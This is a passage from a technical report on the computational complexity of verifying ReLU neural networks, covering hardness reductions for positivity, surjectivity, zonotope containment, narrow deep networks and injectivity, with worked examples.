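Froese and colleagues start from Multicolored Clique, which asks whether a graph whose vertices each have one of p colours contains a clique with exactly one vertex of each colour. It is W[1]-hard in p because Clique reduces to it. The reduction makes p copies of every vertex, one in each colour, and joins two copies of different colours if the original vertices are neighbours. The new graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour exactly when the original graph has a clique of p vertices.

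The network has one input per colour, so d = p however many vertices there are. Each vertex has a positive whole number as its label, and setting an input to a label selects that vertex. For a vertex with label a, three hidden neurons that read the input x of its colour form a spike:

max(0, 8(x − a) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − a)) + max(0, 8(x − a) − 1).

This function is 0 up to x = a − ⅛, rises to 1 at x = a, falls back to 0 at x = a + ⅛ and stays there. Since the labels are different whole numbers, the spikes of one colour never overlap, and their sum is at most 1.

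The network must also test whether the selected vertices are neighbours. A hidden neuron depends on its inputs only through a single weighted sum, so the test uses the sum of two inputs. For an edge between vertices with labels a and b, whose colours have the inputs x and y, let s = x + y − a − b. Three more neurons compute

max(0, 4s + 1) − max(0, 8s) + max(0, 4s − 1).

This function is 1 where x + y = a + b and falls to 0 once x + y differs from a + b by ¼, so it forms a diagonal stripe in the plane of x and y. The output f is the sum of all the spikes and stripes, which takes three hidden neurons for each vertex and three for each edge.

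One example is a graph with two colours, where the vertices of the first colour have labels 1 and 2, those of the second have labels 4 and 8, and the edges are 1–4 and 2–8. The graph has four vertices and two edges, so the network has 3 · (4 + 2) = 18 hidden neurons. The network's stripes lie along x + y = 5 and x + y = 10.

| Input (x, y) | Spike in x | Spike in y | Stripe | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
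| (1, 4), an edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 8), an edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 8), no edge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 4), no edge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1.05, 4) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| (1.5, 3.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network reaches its maximum, 3, only at the two edges. The pair (1, 8) gives 2 because its sum, 9, lies on neither stripe. The spikes are necessary because a point like (1.5, 3.5), in the last row, can lie on a stripe without corresponding to any vertices.

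The function f is the sum of p spike terms, one for each colour, and p(p − 1)/2 stripe terms, one for each pair of colours. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so f is at most T = p + p(p − 1)/2. If a clique has one vertex of each colour, f equals T at the labels of those vertices, because every term is 1 there.

Conversely, if f exceeds T − 1 at some input, then no term is 0 there. Each coordinate therefore lies within ⅛ of exactly one label, which selects one vertex per colour. The sum of any two coordinates lies within ¼ of the sum of the two selected labels. Since the stripe term for these two colours is positive, some edge also has a label sum within ¼ of the coordinate sum. The two label sums are whole numbers less than ½ apart, so they are equal. If different pairs of labels always have different sums, the edge joins the two selected vertices. This holds for every pair of colours, so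 the selected vertices form a clique. If the graph has no such clique, the maximum of f is therefore at most T − 1.

The argument fails if two pairs share a sum. Suppose the first colour has labels 1 and 2, the second has 3 and 4, and a third has the single label 10. Let the edges be 1–4, 2–10 and 3–10. The only candidate for a clique is {2, 3, 10}, but 2 and 3 are not neighbours. However, the edge 1–4 produces a stripe along x + y = 5, and 2 + 3 is also 5. At (2, 3, 10) all six terms therefore equal 1, so the network reaches T = 6 although the graph has no clique.

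To prevent this, the labels form a Sidon set, a set of positive whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One can build such a set greedily by always adding the smallest number that creates no repeated sum, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. The nth number is at most on the order of n³, so the labels stay small. Each hidden neuron has at most two inputs, so Froese and colleagues conclude that even small, sparse weights don't make verification easy.

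Finally, adding an output bias of 1 − T gives a network g whose maximum is 1 if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and at most 0 otherwise. In the example the bias is −2, so g(1, 4) = 1 and g(1, 8) = 0. This is a parameterized reduction from Multicolored Clique to positivity, so positivity is W[1]-hard for 2-layer networks when parameterized by d. Froese and colleagues also derived a matching running-time bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the W[1]-hardness does not depend on that hypothesis. Related constructions give hardness results for Lipschitz constants and, for deeper networks, hardness for higher classes of the W-hierarchy.

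The problem's hardness is also bounded from above, because it belongs to W[P]. This class contains the problems whose yes-instances have certificates of at most f(p) · log N bits, for some computable function f of the parameter p, that can be checked in FPT time. For a 2-layer network without biases, the certificate in the first section consists of d − 1 hidden neurons. With ten inputs and a million neurons, naming nine of them takes about 180 bits, whereas an activation pattern takes a million. For networks with biases, Froese and colleagues specify a linear region by d + 1 of its corners, each a point where d hyperplanes meet. They do not know whether the problem lies in any class W[t] below W[P], or whether it is W[2]-hard.

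### Removing the biases

The network g needs biases to place its spikes and stripes. Several consequences require a network without any, so Froese and colleagues remove them at the cost of one additional input, y. (From here on, x stands for the vector of the original inputs.)

Replacing every bias b with b · y works for positive y but can fail for negative y. The new network has the same output as g at y = 1 and has no biases, so for every positive y it outputs y · g(x/y), which has the same sign as g(x/y). In the example, the output bias −2 becomes −2y, and at y = −1 the input (0, 0, −1) gives the output 2 whether or not the graph has a clique.

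Each hidden bias b becomes b · y, and the output bias b becomes b · |y|, which takes two more hidden neurons because |y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y). Replacing b with b · |y| everywhere would treat y and −y alike, but neurons in the first hidden layer cannot use |y| because computing it takes a hidden layer.

This works because of the way in which the spikes and stripes combine their neurons. Write z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the weighted sums of the three neurons in a spike, so that the spike is max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) + max(0, z₃). Changing the sign of every input changes the sign of each z. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for any z, the spike changes by z₁ − z₂ + z₃. At y = 1 this is

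(8(x − a) + 1) − 16(x − a) + (8(x − a) − 1) = 0,

where x is the one coordinate that the spike reads. The spike keeps its value, and the same calculation works for the stripes. So the new network, h, satisfies h(−x, −1) = h(x, 1) = g(x).

In the remaining case, y = 0, the three neurons of each spike all switch at the same place, so their contributions cancel and h is 0. Therefore h is positive somewhere exactly when g is positive somewhere. In the example, h has three inputs and 20 hidden neurons, with h(1, 4, 1) = 1, h(−1, −4, −1) = 1 and h(2, 8, 2) = 2.

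In general the input dimension rises from p to p + 1, so positivity remains W[1]-hard in d for networks without biases. The earlier argument about small balls also applies to h and doesn't change the number of inputs, so verifying a 2-layer network on a tiny ball around one input is not FPT in d either, unless FPT = W[1].

### Zonotopes

Positivity without biases has an exact counterpart in geometry. Given vectors g₁, …, g_n, the corresponding zonotope is the set of all points

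t₁g₁ + … + t_n g_n, where every tᵢ lies between 0 and 1.

The zonotope is the sum of the line segments from the origin to each vector. In the plane, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the unit square, and adding (1, 1) gives a hexagon. Zonotope containment is the problem of deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another, and it has applications in robotics and control.

To translate a 2-layer network without biases into zonotopes, first rescale the hidden neurons so that every output weight is 1 or −1. The weight vectors of the neurons with output weight 1 generate a zonotope Z⁺, and those of the other neurons generate Z⁻. For a given input x, consider the largest value of z · x over all points z in Z⁺. To reach it, set tᵢ to 1 if gᵢ · x is positive and to 0 otherwise. The result is the sum of the terms max(0, gᵢ · x), which is exactly what the neurons with output weight 1 contribute.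 The network's output is therefore

(largest value of z · x on Z⁺) − (largest value of z · x on Z⁻).

If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, the first term never exceeds the second, so the output is never positive. If Z⁺ has a point outside Z⁻, some hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and an input x perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing toward the point's side, makes the output positive. So the network has a positive output for some input exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. Every pair of zonotopes also comes from such a network, so deciding whether the output can be positive is equivalent to deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in another.

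The two-input network from the first section, without its biases, computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂). Here Z⁺ is the unit square and Z⁻ is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The corner (1, 0) of the square is not on the diagonal, and x = (1, −1) separates it from the diagonal. The output at this input is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Changing the sign of every output weight swaps Z⁺ and Z⁻. The diagonal lies inside the square, so the resulting network is never positive.

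Froese and colleagues use this equivalence to show that zonotope non-containment is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension. For instance, the graph with two colours becomes a pair of zonotopes in three dimensions, where Z⁺ is the sum of 12 segments and Z⁻ the sum of 8. Hardness also carries over in the other direction. Zonotope containment was already known to be coNP-hard, and Froese and colleagues acknowledge in their injectivity paper that this implies that 2-layer positivity is NP-hard. They consider their own reduction from weighted graphs more direct.

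The geometric form also gives an algorithm. A zonotope with n segments in d dimensions has O(n^(d−1)) corners, and it lies inside another zonotope if all its corners do. A linear program can check each corner, so the total time is n^(d−1) · poly(N). This saves a factor of n over listing all the network's regions, but d remains in the exponent.

### Surjectivity and the maximum

Deciding surjectivity of 2-layer networks is W[1]-hard in d, and the proof uses the network h. Since h has no biases, it is surjective exactly when it is positive at one input and negative at another. At the input where y = 1 and all other coordinates are 0, every spike and stripe vanishes, so h equals 1 − T, which is negative when there are at least two colours. So h is surjective exactly when it is positive somewhere.

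Surjectivity is no harder than positivity for these networks. Froese and colleagues show in the injectivity paper that one can check in polynomial time whether a 2-layer network without biases is zero everywhere and, if it isn't, find an input with a non-zero output. If that output is positive, changing the sign of all the output weights makes it negative. Surjectivity then depends only on whether the network is positive anywhere, which makes the problem NP-complete for one output. For two or more outputs, they leave open whether the problem is in NP and suspect that it is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

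Approximating the maximum of a 2-layer network over a polyhedron within any constant factor is W[1]-hard in d. Consider the network g on the box where every input lies between 0 and the cube of the number of vertices. This box contains all the labels. The maximum of g over it is 1 if the graph has a suitable clique and at most 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that guaranteed a value within a factor of 1,000 of the maximum would return at least 0.001 in the first case and at most 0 in the second, so it would solve Multicolored Clique. The same argument works for any other factor.

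This result depends on measuring the error as a factor, which is a strict standard when the true maximum may be close to zero. An additive error bound is easier to meet. With ten colours, the outputs of g range from −54 to at most 1, and the reduction requires distinguishing a maximum of 1 from a maximum of 0. An algorithm whose error could be as large as a tenth of the output range could not do this, so the reduction doesn't rule out an FPT algorithm with that accuracy.

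## Verification of deep networks and of narrow networks

Positivity is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d even for networks with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity of ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, so each additional layer raises the hardness by one level of the W-hierarchy. When the depth is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even with a single input, and it remains so if every layer has only a few neurons.

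### Evaluating a formula layer by layer

The proof for three or more layers is simpler than the one for two. A network with one hidden layer has to select vertices and test edges in a single step, so the vertex labels needed distinct pairwise sums. With a second hidden layer, the network can first decode its inputs and then compute with the results.

The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment with exactly p true variables. The formula alternates between AND and OR, level by level, with an AND at the top. For formulas with t ≥ 2 levels, this problem is W[t]-hard in p, even if no variable is negated when t is even, or every variable is negated when t is odd.

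Dominating Set, which asks whether some p vertices include or neighbour every vertex of a graph, is an example with t = 2. Let the graph be a path of four vertices, numbered in order, and let zᵢ be true if the solution contains vertex i. The formula is

(z₁ or z₂) and (z₁ or z₂ or z₃) and (z₂ or z₃ or z₄) and (z₃ or z₄).

The network has p inputs, and each one is the index of a true variable. For p = 2, the input (2, 3) makes z₂ and z₃ true. The first hidden layer decodes these indices with the three-neuron spikes from the previous section. There is one spike for each pair of an input x_c and a variable zᵢ, and it peaks at x_c = i. The value of zᵢ is the sum of its spikes over all inputs.

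Each later layer computes one level of the formula. Let S be the sum of the m values that an operation combines. Two neurons compute each operation:

OR: max(0, S) − max(0, S − 1),

AND: max(0, S − m + 1) − max(0, S − m).

The OR equals S up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on, so it is positive exactly when at least one of its values is. The AND is positive only if all m values are positive, because m − 1 values of at most 1 cannot add up to more than m − 1. Its second neuron never switches on as long as no value exceeds 1. The output layer has no ReLU, so it computes the topmost AND simply as S − m + 1. In the example, m is 4 at the top, and the network gives these values:

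| Input (x₁, x₂) | ORs for vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 | f |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| (2.05, 3) | 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| (2.5, 3) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

If p true variables satisfy the formula, every true operation has the value , and so does the output. Conversely, suppose the output is positive at some input. Then every OR just below the top is positive, so each has a positive value beneath it, and so on down to the spikes. The variables with positive spikes therefore satisfy the formula. If there are fewer than p of them, for instance because two inputs correspond to the same variable, more variables can be made true without falsifying the formula, since it has no negations.

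A formula with t levels needs one hidden layer for decoding and one for each level except the top, which the output layer computes. The network therefore has ℓ = t + 1 layers. Since d = p, the parameter is unchanged, so W[t]-hardness of the formula problem implies W[ℓ − 1]-hardness of positivity.

For odd t, the lowest level consists of ANDs of negated variables, such as "not z₂ and not z₅". The network computes each AND as max(0, 1 − S), where S is the sum of its variables' values. Such a formula is easier to satisfy when fewer variables are true. It would therefore be easier to satisfy if an input were halfway between two whole numbers, where it selects no variable, or if two inputs were equal. To prevent this, Froese and colleagues add a term for each input, which reaches 1 only when the input is a whole number from 1 to n, where n is the number of variables. For each pair of inputs, they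 add min(1, |x_c − x_c′|), which reaches 1 only if the two inputs are at least 1 apart. The output can be positive only if all these terms are close to 1.

Partly true variables cause another difficulty. At x₁ = 2 + 1/16, the spike for z₂ and "not z₂" are both ½, so both would count as positive. A threshold ε = 1/(M + 1) prevents this, where M is the largest number of values that any OR combines. The ANDs above the lowest level are made steeper, so that they are positive only if each of their values exceeds 1 − ε. An OR that exceeds 1 − ε must contain a value above (1 − ε)/M, which equals ε. But an AND of negated variables is below ε if any of its variables has a spike above 1 − ε, so a variable with such a spike can no longer count as false.

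The same hardness holds for networks without biases, for surjectivity, and for approximating the maximum over a polyhedron within any constant factor. Positivity is already W[1]-hard with two layers, which rules out an FPT algorithm unless FPT = W[1]. Hardness at higher levels of the W-hierarchy is stronger evidence against such an algorithm. An FPT algorithm for 3-layer positivity would imply FPT = W[2], which is a stronger consequence than FPT = W[1] because W[1] is contained in W[2].

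### One input that names all the variables

For a fixed input dimension d, ComputeRegions takes polynomial time only if the depth is fixed too. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is NP-hard even for d = 1 when the depth is unlimited.

The proof encodes the p inputs of the formula network as a single number. Each of the n variables has an index from 0 to n − 1, and the indices of the p true variables are the digits of that number in base n. With n = 10 and p = 3, the input 472 means that variables 4, 7 and 2 are true.

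The first p hidden layers read off the digits, starting with the largest. To compare x with a whole number c, a layer uses two neurons:

step_c(x) = max(0, 2(x − c) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − c)).

This function is 0 up to x = c − ½ and 1 from x = c on. At x = 472, the steps at 100, 200, 300 and 400 are 1 and those at 500 to 900 are 0, so their sum is the first digit, 4. One more neuron passes on x. The second layer can then compute the remainder, 472 − 4 · 100 = 72, in its weighted sums and compare it with 10, 20, …, 90. Seven of these steps are 1, so the second digit is 7. The third layer compares the remainder 2 with the numbers 1 to 9. Additional neurons carry the finished digits forward, and after p layers the digits become the inputs of the formula network.

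A continuous function cannot compute the correct digits of every real number, because digits change abruptly. At x = 399.75, for example, the step at 400 is ½, and the three "digits" come out as 3.5, 4.5 and 4.5. These incorrect digits do no harm because, if the formula has no suitable assignment, the formula network is not positive for any real inputs. If the formula has one, the earlier layers only need to decode the one whole number that encodes it.

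The complete network has ℓ = p + t + 1 layers for a formula with t levels. For fixed t, this is a parameterized reduction from p to ℓ, so positivity with one input is W[t]-hard in the number of layers ℓ for every t. The reduction takes polynomial time even when p is large, and the formula problem is NP-hard if p is unrestricted, so positivity with unlimited depth is para-NP-hard in d. When parameterized by ℓ, however, the problem with one input is in XP, by ComputeRegions.

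Inputs and layers can also substitute for each other. With d inputs, each needs to hold only about p/d digits, and different parts of the same layer can decode the inputs in parallel. The depth is then ⌈p/d⌉ + t + 1. For p = 12 and a two-level formula (t = 2), the network needs 15 layers with one input, 7 with three inputs, and 4 with twelve.

Surjectivity is an exception at d = 1, where it can be decided in polynomial time at any depth. As explained earlier, f is surjective exactly when f₀, the same network with all its biases set to zero, takes both positive and negative values. With a single input, f₀ is a straight line on either side of zero, so f₀(1) and f₀(−1) determine it. The network is therefore surjective exactly when one of these two values is positive and the other is negative, which can be checked by evaluating f₀ twice.

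This shortcut does not work with two inputs, because there is a circle of directions from the origin instead of two, and f₀ may change sign many times along it. Froese and colleagues start from the one-input network and modify its first hidden layer so that the signals return to zero for large x. They then add the input y from the previous section to get a bias-free network with two inputs. The modification makes this new network zero wherever y = 0. The new network is negative at (0, 1), so it is surjective exactly when it is positive somewhere. Deciding surjectivity is therefore NP-hard for d = 2, and W[t]-hard in ℓ for every t.

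### Where positivity lies in the W-hierarchy

Froese and colleagues' main open question is whether ℓ-layer positivity, parameterized by d, is in W[ℓ − 1] as well as hard for it. If it is, and the classes of the W-hierarchy differ, then no FPT-time algorithm can convert every ℓ-layer network into an equivalent one with ℓ − 1 layers.

Even the 2-layer case is unresolved. As a first step, the paper proposes checking whether the problem belongs to a related hierarchy based on threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are true. A ReLU neuron is more like a threshold gate than an AND or OR gate because it adds up all its inputs.

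The paper leaves open whether the three-layer problem is even in W[P]. A direct extension of its 2-layer certificate appears to show that it is. The corners of a region of the first hidden layer identify that region and the affine functions that the second layer receives there. The corners of a smaller region inside it then identify the activation pattern of both layers. For any fixed number of layers, the extended certificate lists on the order of d² neurons per layer, which is short enough for W[P].

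Froese and colleagues prove membership in W[P] for networks with one input neuron and the parameter ℓ. Each linear region of such a network is an interval, and two neurons per hidden layer are enough to identify its endpoints. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, this certificate takes about 200 bits, whereas an activation pattern takes 10,000. This version of the problem is W[t]-hard for every t, so it can't belong to any class W[t] unless the W hierarchy collapses to that class.

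### Networks of constant width

The one-input networks above are deep but also wide, since every layer that reads a digit has about 2n neurons. Narrow layers make verification easier when depth is also bounded, because the two bounds together limit the neuron count.

Limiting width alone makes verification easier only in the extreme case of width 1. Each hidden layer then turns one number into another by a function that either never decreases or never increases, and a chain of such functions has the same property. With one input, the network's largest value over an interval is therefore at one of the interval's ends. Bournez and colleagues show that such a network with L hidden layers computes a function with at most 2L + 2 affine pieces, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time. More inputs make little difference, because the single neuron in the first layer depends only on one weighted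 sum of them.

Verification is already NP-complete at width 4 with one input. Bournez and colleagues prove this by reduction from 3-SAT. They encode a complete truth assignment as an input between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". For example, the assignment "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

A ReLU network can compute the first digit of x if x is written in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3. A first digit of 1 places x between ¼ and ½, and a first digit of 3 places it between ¾ and 1, so the network's output can rise gradually from 1 to 3 between ½ and ¾. The network computes a function lead(x) that is 1 up to ½, rises as 8x − 3 to reach 3 at ¾, and then stays there. The remaining digits are those of 4x − lead(x). For x = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4, this gives 7/4 − 1 = ¾, which is 0.3 in base 4. Binary digits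 would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and a ReLU network computes a continuous function.

To evaluate a clause, the network reads all the digits of x one at a time and moves each to the end of the number, which restores x for the next clause. The network also keeps a second value that records which clauses the assignment violates and ends at 0 only if there are none. Storing and computing with these two values takes three neurons per layer. The depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

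This width-3 network works for inputs that encode an assignment, but verification has to cover every real number between 0 and 1. The network must therefore also detect inputs that don't encode one, such as 0.2 in base 4. Bournez and colleagues do this with a function that removes a leading digit of 1 or 3 and sends almost every other number to 1. Applying it n times gives 0 at the 2ⁿ encodings. Because the resulting function is continuous, it must also have some other zeros, but these lie very close to shorter encodings, and another part of the network fills in their missing digits. A fourth neuron in each layer carries the result of this test to the output layer, which adds it to the number of violated clauses.

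The final output is 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least ½ on the whole interval if it is not. Subtracting this output from ¼ therefore gives a network whose output is positive for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The complexity of verification at widths 2 and 3 remains open when the input can be any point in the interval. At width 3, verification is NP-complete if only inputs that encode assignments are considered, but no neuron is left to carry the result of testing for such inputs past the clauses. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is NP-hard at width 2.

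### A reduction from Subset Sum

The following derivation was made for this report and does not come from a published paper. It uses six neurons per layer instead of four, but its proof is much shorter. It starts from Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive whole numbers a₀, …, a_(n−1), called weights, add up to exactly a target T. Let A be the sum of all the weights.

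The network has one input x, which names a subset in binary: aᵢ belongs to the subset if the binary form of x contains 2^i. The layers read the bits from the largest to the smallest and keep three running values. These are the unread remainder y, which starts at x, the sum s of the chosen weights, and a penalty p, both of which start at 0. (From here on, p is this penalty and not a parameter.) The layer for aᵢ computes

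u = y − 2^i + 1 and b = min(1, max(0, u)),

and then makes three changes:

- It replaces y by y − 2^i · b.
- It adds aᵢ · b to s.
- It adds min(b, 1 − b) to p.

After the layer for a₀, the network returns

f(x) = ½ − |s − T| − A · p.

If y is a whole number, b is the correct bit. When y is at least 2^i, u is at least 1, so b is 1. When y is at most 2^i − 1, u is at most 0, so b is 0. If y is not a whole number, b can lie strictly between 0 and 1, which increases the penalty.

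Each layer needs six neurons. Three compute max(0, u), max(0, u − ½) and max(0, u − 1). The first minus the third is b, and the first plus the third minus twice the second is min(b, 1 − b). The other three pass on y, s and p. One neuron is enough for each, because s and p are never negative, and a negative input x has the same effect as x = 0. A final hidden layer computes |s − T| with two neurons and passes on p with a third. The network therefore has n + 1 hidden layers, so ℓ = n + 2.

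Take the weights 3, 5 and 6 with target 8, and let them correspond to the binary places 4, 2 and 1. The input 6 = 4 + 2 should select 3 and 5. The layers compute:

| Place 2^i | Weight | u | b | New y | New s | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The output is ½ − |8 − 8| − 14 · 0 = ½, which is positive.

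For the general proof, suppose first that some subset of the weights adds up to T. Let x be the sum of 2^i over the weights in the subset. Then x and every remainder are whole numbers, so each b is the correct bit. Therefore s = T, p = 0, and the output is ½.

Conversely, suppose that f(x) > 0 for some real number x. Then |s − T| + A · p < ½. Round each b to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let s′ be the sum of the weights whose b becomes 1. Rounding changes each b by exactly min(b, 1 − b), and these amounts add up to p. No weight is larger than A, so s′ differs from s by at most A · p. It follows that

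|s′ − T| ≤ |s − T| + A · p < ½.

Both s′ and T are whole numbers, so they are equal, and the weights that make up s′ are a solution. This holds even if the rounded bits are not the binary form of x.

The penalty is necessary. With the same weights and target 7, there is no solution, because the possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. But at x = 3.5, b is ½ in every layer, so s is half of 14, which equals the target. Without the penalty, the output would be ½. The penalty is 3 · ½ = 1.5, which lowers the output to ½ − 14 · 1.5 = −20.5.

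The number 2^i has only i + 1 bits, so an algorithm can construct the network in polynomial time. Positivity is therefore NP-hard for networks with one input and six neurons per layer, and since it is in NP, it is NP-complete.

### Why narrow networks need precise numbers

The Subset Sum network stores only three running values, but one of them, y, initially encodes n independent bits, so a single real number takes the place of n separate inputs. The weights aᵢ also need many bits, because Subset Sum is easy when they are small. An algorithm can then go through the weights one by one and keep a table of all the sums reached so far. For 100 weights of at most 1,000, the table never has more than 100,001 entries.

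The hard networks with one hidden layer in the previous section had small weights but unlimited width, whereas narrow networks use numbers with many digits instead of many neurons.

Ordinary computer arithmetic can run such networks accurately only on small problems. The common double-precision format stores 53 significant bits. For a Subset Sum problem with 60 weights, x can be as large as 2^60 − 1. Between 2^59 and 2^60, the format can represent only every 128th whole number, which leaves no bits for the last seven weights.

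Rescaling does not solve the problem. If x ranges from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 2^n − 1, neighbouring subsets are only about 2^−n apart, and the network has to magnify this difference. In the 3-SAT construction by Bournez and colleagues, two encodings of n variables can be as close as 2 · 4^−n. The test for valid encodings needs even finer resolution, because later layers could amplify a small error until it hides a violated clause. For n variables and m clauses, the test's steepest pieces have width 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2). With ten variables and ten clauses, this is 4^−332, or about 10^−200. The construction still runs in polynomial time, since writing this number takes only about 660 bits.

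The growth of errors is particularly clear when a network applies the same block of layers repeatedly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) constructs a block of width 4 that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Two numbers hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of the current position, again in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3. A third is working space, and a fourth becomes positive and stays positive once the machine reads an invalid digit. Each move along the tape multiplies one of the two tape numbers, and any error in it, by 4. A rounding error of 10^−16 reaches the size of a whole digit after about 27 moves.

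With exact arithmetic, the difficulty of verifying such a repeated block depends on whether the number of steps is limited and how the limit is written. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given box reaches another given box within the allowed number of steps. If the limit is written as one mark per step, the repeated block is no larger than an ordinary deep network of similar description length, and the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, 20 digits can stand for a million steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, which provably contains problems outside NP. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every instance. The width is 4 in all three cases.

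Tolerating small errors in the output does not make verification easy. If a Subset Sum instance has no solution, s′ differs from T by at least 1, so the network's output is at most −½. If it has a solution, the maximum output is ½, so any method that estimated the maximum with an error below ½ would solve Subset Sum. *Iterated Narrow Networks* includes a similar result for networks that use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLU. Even if a verifier only has to distinguish outputs within δ of a target set from outputs more than 2δ away, the problem is NP-complete at width 6.

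Limiting the precision of the values inside the network has a much greater effect. If each hidden neuron can output only V different values, a layer of width w has at most V^w possible states, and an algorithm can work out which are reachable one layer at a time. With two neurons per layer and 8-bit values, each layer has at most 65,536 states, however deep the network is. With six neurons per layer, the limit is about 2.8 × 10^14, which is too many to list in practice but still does not grow with depth. Binarized networks, whose neurons have only two possible outputs, have at most 2^w states per layer.

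## Properties that are easier to check in shallow or convex networks

Some questions about networks with one hidden layer are easier than positivity. Deciding whether a ReLU layer ever gives two different inputs the same output is FPT in d, and deciding whether a 2-layer network is zero everywhere takes only polynomial time. Both problems become hard with a second hidden layer, but some properties of convex networks stay easy to check at any depth.

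### Injectivity

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Users need this property when they have to recover the input from the output, as in some generative models. Consider a single layer of w neurons that computes the vector max(0, Wx), with no output layer after it. (Puthawala and colleagues showed in 2022 that the question for layers with biases reduces to this case.)

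The neurons' hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. The same researchers found that the layer is injective exactly when, in every cell, the weight vectors of the active neurons span the d-dimensional input space.

If the weight vectors of the neurons that are on in some cell don't span the space, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and moving an input in that cell slightly in that direction doesn't change the output. Conversely, suppose two different inputs x and y give the same output. Each neuron is then either on at both, with the same weighted sum, or off at both. The same is true at every point between x and y, so the output is constant along the segment joining them. Some piece of the segment lies in a single cell, and the weight vectors of the neurons that are on there are all perpendicular to it, so they don't span the space.

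A neuron that is on at x is off at −x. An injective layer must have at least d neurons that are on in the cell around each of these two inputs, so it has at least 2d neurons in total.

Froese and colleagues prove in their injectivity paper that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete. Their reduction starts from a directed graph. Each vertex i has an input xᵢ, except the last, whose value is fixed at 0, and each arrow from i to j becomes a neuron max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). A neuron is on when its arrow points from a larger value to a smaller one, so the arrows of the neurons that are off never form a directed cycle. The weight vectors of the neurons that are on span the space exactly when their arrows connect all the vertices. The layer is therefore non-injective exactly when deleting some cycle-free set of arrows disconnects the graph, and deciding whether such a set exists is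 NP-hard.

The number of inputs grows with the graph, so this result does not rule out a fast algorithm for small d. Applying the criterion to every cell takes on the order of w^d steps. The same paper gives a search that takes only (d + 1)^d · poly(N) time. It looks for an input where the neurons that are on do not span the space:

1. Keep a set S of neurons that must be on, which is empty at first. The candidates are the inputs at which every neuron in S has a weighted sum of at least 0.
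2. If the weight vectors in S span the space, or if the origin is the only candidate, give up this branch.
3. Ignore all neurons whose weight vectors are combinations of those in S, since they add nothing to the span.
4. Use a linear program to look for a candidate at which all the remaining neurons are off. If there is one, the layer is not injective.
5. Otherwise, at least one remaining neuron is on or at its boundary at every candidate. Find at most d + 1 neurons for which this is still true, and start a new branch for each, with that neuron added to S.

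Step 5 relies on Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them also have no point in common. Here, each set consists of the candidates at which a particular neuron is off. Linear programming duality gives a way to find these d + 1 or fewer sets in polynomial time. Each branching step adds to S a weight vector outside its span, so no branch is longer than d steps. For five inputs and 1,000 neurons, the search has on the order of 6^5 = 7,776 branches, whereas w^d is 10^15.

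For example, take two inputs and the neurons max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₁). They cannot all be off, because that would require x₁ < x₂ < 0 < x₁. The search therefore branches on all three. In the first branch the candidates satisfy x₁ ≥ x₂, and the linear program finds (1, −1), where the other two neurons are off. The layer is not injective, because (1, −1) and (1.5, −0.5) both give the output (2, 0, 0).

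This search does not work for positivity. Injectivity depends only on the span of the weight vectors, which can grow at most d times. Positivity depends on the sum of all the neurons' contributions, which cannot be determined from d active neurons alone.

For networks with ℓ ≥ 3 layers, non-injectivity is W[ℓ − 2]-hard in d. To prove this, Froese and colleagues take a network f with ℓ − 1 layers and add an input t. The new network outputs all the coordinates of x, together with

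h(x, t) = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

Because x is part of the output, two different inputs can give the same output only if they differ in t alone. If f(x) ≤ 0, the slope of h in t is always 1 or 3, so different values of t give different outputs. But if f(x) = 1, h rises until t = 0, falls until t = 1 and then rises again, so t = −1 and t = 1 both give −1. For any other positive f(x), there are also two values of t that give the same output. The new network is therefore non-injective exactly when f is positive somewhere. It has one layer more than f, and deciding whether f is positive somewhere is W[ℓ − 2]-hard.

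### Zero functions and convex functions

In a 2-layer network f, each hidden neuron bends the graph of f along a hyperplane. Near a point that lies on only one of these hyperplanes, neurons with other hyperplanes are affine, so only the neurons that share this hyperplane can bend f. Together they bend f the same way along the whole hyperplane, so checking one point is enough.

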